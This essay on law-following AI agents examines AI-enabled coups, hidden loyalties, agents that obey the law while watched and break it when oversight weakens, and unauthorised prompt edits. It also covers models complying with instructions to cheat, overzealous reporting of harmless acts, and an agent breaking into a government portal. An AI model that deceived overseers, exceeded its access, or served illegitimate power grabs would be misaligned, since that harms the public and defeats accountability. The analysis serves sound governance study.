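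The argument also rests on the assumption that some of the helpers will refuse or talk, and that leaders know it. Suppose an unlawful order needs 50 people, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 92 per cent. If AI systems do most of the work and only three people are needed, it falls to 14 per cent. But people often obey. Federal agencies stopped using Claude as soon as President Trump told them to, although a judge later held his order unlawful. In 1973 President Nixon's attorney general and then the deputy refused to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate and left office, before a third official, Robert Bork, agreed to do it. The prosecutor still lost his job, but the public learned from the refusals that something was badly wrong.

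AI systems must also be able to replace the helpers. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, and notes a common view that robotics is advancing more slowly. If that view is right, a president could replace the officials who freeze bank accounts well before replacing the police who control the streets. A frontier developer's workforce would be easier to replace than an army's, because nearly all its staff work at computers.

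The next assumption is that the AI will obey the leader. Davidson and his co-authors describe three routes. A leader could openly staff an institution with systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into systems it sells to the military. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them for planning, hacking and persuasion.

One objection is that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably obey anyone. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that this creates a further danger, because plotters would have to trust AI with power while no longer having people to check it, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it should not reassure anyone else.

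Finally, other checks must fail to make up for the lost human restraint. AI agents can leave complete logs, which are less vulnerable to intimidation than witness testimony, though they help only if somebody outside the leader's control can read them. Courts and elections would also still exist. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a leader could have an agent's memory erased, and that the agent would not fear prison or have any reason to trade evidence for a lighter sentence.

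The argument is more convincing for workplaces than for coups. An agency or company that automates its work loses potential witnesses gradually, long before AI could take over a country, and there may be no single moment when anyone would think to object.

### Agents that are loyal within the law

O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build agents that serve their principal (the person or body instructing them) but refuse to break the law on its behalf. They contrast these agents with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would harm its principal too much. They expect a market for AI henchmen because refusing to break the law limits what an agent can do for a customer.

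Some proposals would make the AI agent itself a "legal actor", with legal duties but not necessarily any rights. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) draws a parallel with existing Spanish law but questions whether the idea is technically feasible. An agent might obey the law while testers watch it and break the law once oversight weakens.

O'Keefe and colleagues think that requiring the agents to obey every law could be too burdensome, so they give priority to the core of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law. Because many crimes depend on intent, which an AI may not have, for now they ask whether a person who did the same thing would probably be breaking the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than forty scholars on such questions and is not presented as a consensus.

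An AI that follows human preferences may still break the law, because the person giving the orders may want a crime committed. This answers a reader of O'Keefe's earlier post *Law-Following AI 1*, who objected that such an AI would obey any obviously good law anyway.

When the law is unclear, an agent could rely on its own reading or predict what a court would decide. Its own reading might be very unorthodox, and thousands of copies might act on it. Predicting a court's decision would at least tie the agent to the views of human judges. Federal judges make similar predictions about how a state's highest court would read state law. The agent's prediction could not factor in the chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon, since none of these makes an act legal. Prediction helps much less with the many rules on the executive branch that courts are unlikely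 ever to consider.

### Where the duty would lie

Liability after the fact is the most familiar way to enforce such a duty. A legislature could make a developer pay whenever its agent was not law-following, broke a legal duty and caused harm. Liability would do little to restrain governments, because they have immunities. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who has a prisoner's medicine withheld, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under section 1983, and the state will probably pay. If an AI warden deceives the medical staff into withholding the medicine, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the software is not a "person" under the statute, the staff acted innocently and the state is immune.

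O'Keefe and colleagues therefore prefer to test agents before deployment if they will hold sensitive government powers. In a shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say that officials must verify that an agent will obey the law "even when instructed not to". A government could make this a condition of procurement, but an administration that wanted agents to break the law on command would drop the condition. A statute would be harder to remove, especially if it let courts set aside decisions made by an agent that had not passed the test.

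O'Keefe and colleagues are less sure about private companies, because they worry that requiring approval would burden innovation and personal liberty. They suggest that developers might at least disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably. Private agents could also refuse to deal with agents that lack a certificate, and chips could be designed not to run them, though restricting software this way would give the chipmaker or the government a good deal of power.

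A simpler remedy would be to keep AI agents out of prisons, police forces and armies. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that governments could do this for long, because agents may improve public services, foreign rivals will use them, and officials may need trusted AI to supervise untrusted AI. These are reasons to use agents somewhere in government, but they don't justify letting an agent order an arrest.

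### An order that is plainly illegal

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president in 2032 who orders a team of military cyber agents to assassinate an election opponent. They point out that the order would be unlawful even if the president were immune from prosecution for it, which is how some judges read *Trump v. United States* (2024). A soldier who obeyed could go to prison. In 1971, a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering civilians at My Lai, although he argued that he had followed orders.

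A law-following agent should refuse, and so should a company's agent if the chief executive tells it to delete documents that a court has demanded. But a leader can divide the order among several agents. One might look up the candidate's travel plans, another might search for flaws in a car's software, and a third might install an update. None of them would see that its task was part of a murder. Human conspirators divide their work too, but people gossip and work out the plan. Agents could do so only if their designers let them share information and question the purpose of a task.

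### An order whose legality is in dispute

In May 2025 a trade court ruled President Trump's emergency tariffs unlawful. An appeals court let the government keep collecting them while the case continued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs in February 2026. An AI customs agent that correctly predicted this outcome might have stopped collecting in June 2025. It would have been right about the law, but it would have overridden the appeals court's decision. An agent should therefore follow the court order in force, even if it expects a higher court to disagree.

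A harder case arises before any judge has ruled. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an AI agent may sometimes have to take legal risks. A sensible design would let it take more risk when a court could undo the harm. The government can refund a tariff with interest, so an AI agent collecting tariffs should normally obey and record its doubts. Bringing somebody back from a foreign prison is much harder. In March 2025 Judge James Boasberg told the government to turn round planes taking Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador. The planes continued, and the government disputed that his order covered them. An AI agent managing those flights should have held them or asked the judge what he meant.

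This weakens the objection that law is too uncertain to automate. The agent does not have to settle every legal dispute, but it must identify disputes and wait when necessary. It would still make mistakes, and a leader could exploit its caution by creating legal uncertainty about everything.

### An order from captured institutions

On 23 March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The government had already arrested Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers surrounded the building during the vote. An AI agent that treated the official text as law would have carried out the decrees that followed, perhaps more reliably than civil servants did. Similarly, a founder who holds most of a company's votes can lawfully replace its directors, and the new board can abolish a committee that had the power to halt a release.

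O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should obey the law largely because democratic legislatures make it and independent courts interpret it. That reasoning fails once a leader has jailed the opposition or packed the courts. They also say that law should not be an agent's only constraint, and that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop. But someone must decide when the agent should stop deferring to the law, and a model that could classify a government as illegitimate might do so wrongly.

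The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* suggests that military AI could take no part in a real constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. This works only if there are enough human soldiers. If AI agents run the army's communications and supplies, their withdrawal could decide the outcome.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives the model more discretion. Claude should see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and refuse to help with one even if Anthropic gives the order. It should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. These are better questions to ask about 1933 than whether the decree was valid, but they are much vaguer. Anthropic also says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the document.

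### Who interprets, who edits and who inspects

An AI agent designed to follow the law is only as independent as whoever tells it what the law is. For the executive branch, that is normally the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose authority comes from the president. In August 2002 the office defined torture so narrowly that interrogators could waterboard prisoners, and it didn't withdraw the main opinion until 2004. Until then, an agent that had to accept the office's opinions would have helped with the waterboarding. Letting agents reject those opinions might intrude on the president's constitutional authority, but O'Keefe and colleagues leave that question open. They also worry that one eccentric judge could change the behaviour of every agent in the country, so they suggest sending such disputes to three randomly chosen district judges.

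Whoever can edit the model's instructions can avoid the question of interpretation. In May 2025 xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, which then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The change had bypassed the company's review process. Users noticed because Grok was public, but nobody outside a spy agency would see a similar edit to an agent used inside it. The law could require two officials from different bodies to approve any change, and require a record of it that neither could delete.

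Those records need readers whom the leader can't easily dismiss. Inspectors general examine wrongdoing inside US agencies, yet President Trump removed about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge later found the removals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Copies of an agent's logs could go automatically to a court or a congressional committee with the right security clearance or, for a company, to an outside auditor. The logs would replace some of the testimony that human employees now give, but they would contain a great deal of private information about ordinary people.

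### How current models behave

In experiments published in *Nature* in September 2025, Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues had people delegate tasks in which cheating earned money, including one about reporting income for tax. When told outright to cheat, language models complied far more often than human helpers did. Specific warnings against cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not end it. The stakes were small and nobody committed a crime, so the result is weak evidence about orders to commit murder. It is more worrying for everyday fraud, where employees' reluctance now prevents much of the wrongdoing.

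Models can also treat harmless acts as wrongdoing. When Anthropic tested 14 models in invented organisations in October 2025, some tried to report companies for acts such as putting sugar in sweets. They seem to have reacted to the usual features of a corruption story, without working out whether anyone had broken a law. An official could not rely on such a model to tell an unlawful order from an unusual one.

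An agent may also break the law without anyone wanting it to, as OpenAI's agent did when it broke into Australia's Medicare portal. O'Keefe and colleagues had predicted this kind of failure, because an agent that does not reliably follow its principal's wishes will not reliably follow the law either. OpenAI's agent lacked the safeguards of the company's public models, so the incident is weak evidence about those models. But governments and companies also run internal systems with fewer safeguards, and these are the most likely to receive an unlawful order.

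### Would developers gain a veto over government?

A government that relies on a private model also relies on the developer's judgement about what the model should refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues cite this concern in arguing that the law, rather than company values, should determine what AI agents refuse. Their example is Google's Gemini, which in 2024 refused to draw a "white couple" while drawing couples of other races. An agent that refused only unlawful orders would in principle meet even the Pentagon's demand that models be available for all lawful uses. But the developer would still train the agent's legal judgement, and could present its own preferences as law.

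Human soldiers also decide individually whether to obey an order, so some may refuse while others comply. If every agent in an army is a copy of the same model, they will probably all refuse or all obey. A single training mistake could then halt a lawful operation, or a hidden instruction could make every agent obey unlawful orders. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would restore some of the variety found among human soldiers. Public officials could also write the tests of legal judgement, so that developers would not assess their own models.

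The best protection against a private veto is to limit the effect of a refusal. The agent should stop, state its legal objection and leave the decision to a named official. An official who thinks the order is lawful could then carry it out with human staff and answer for it in court. Using human staff would also restore some of the witnesses lost when AI systems carry out orders, provided the government still employs enough people who know how to do the job.
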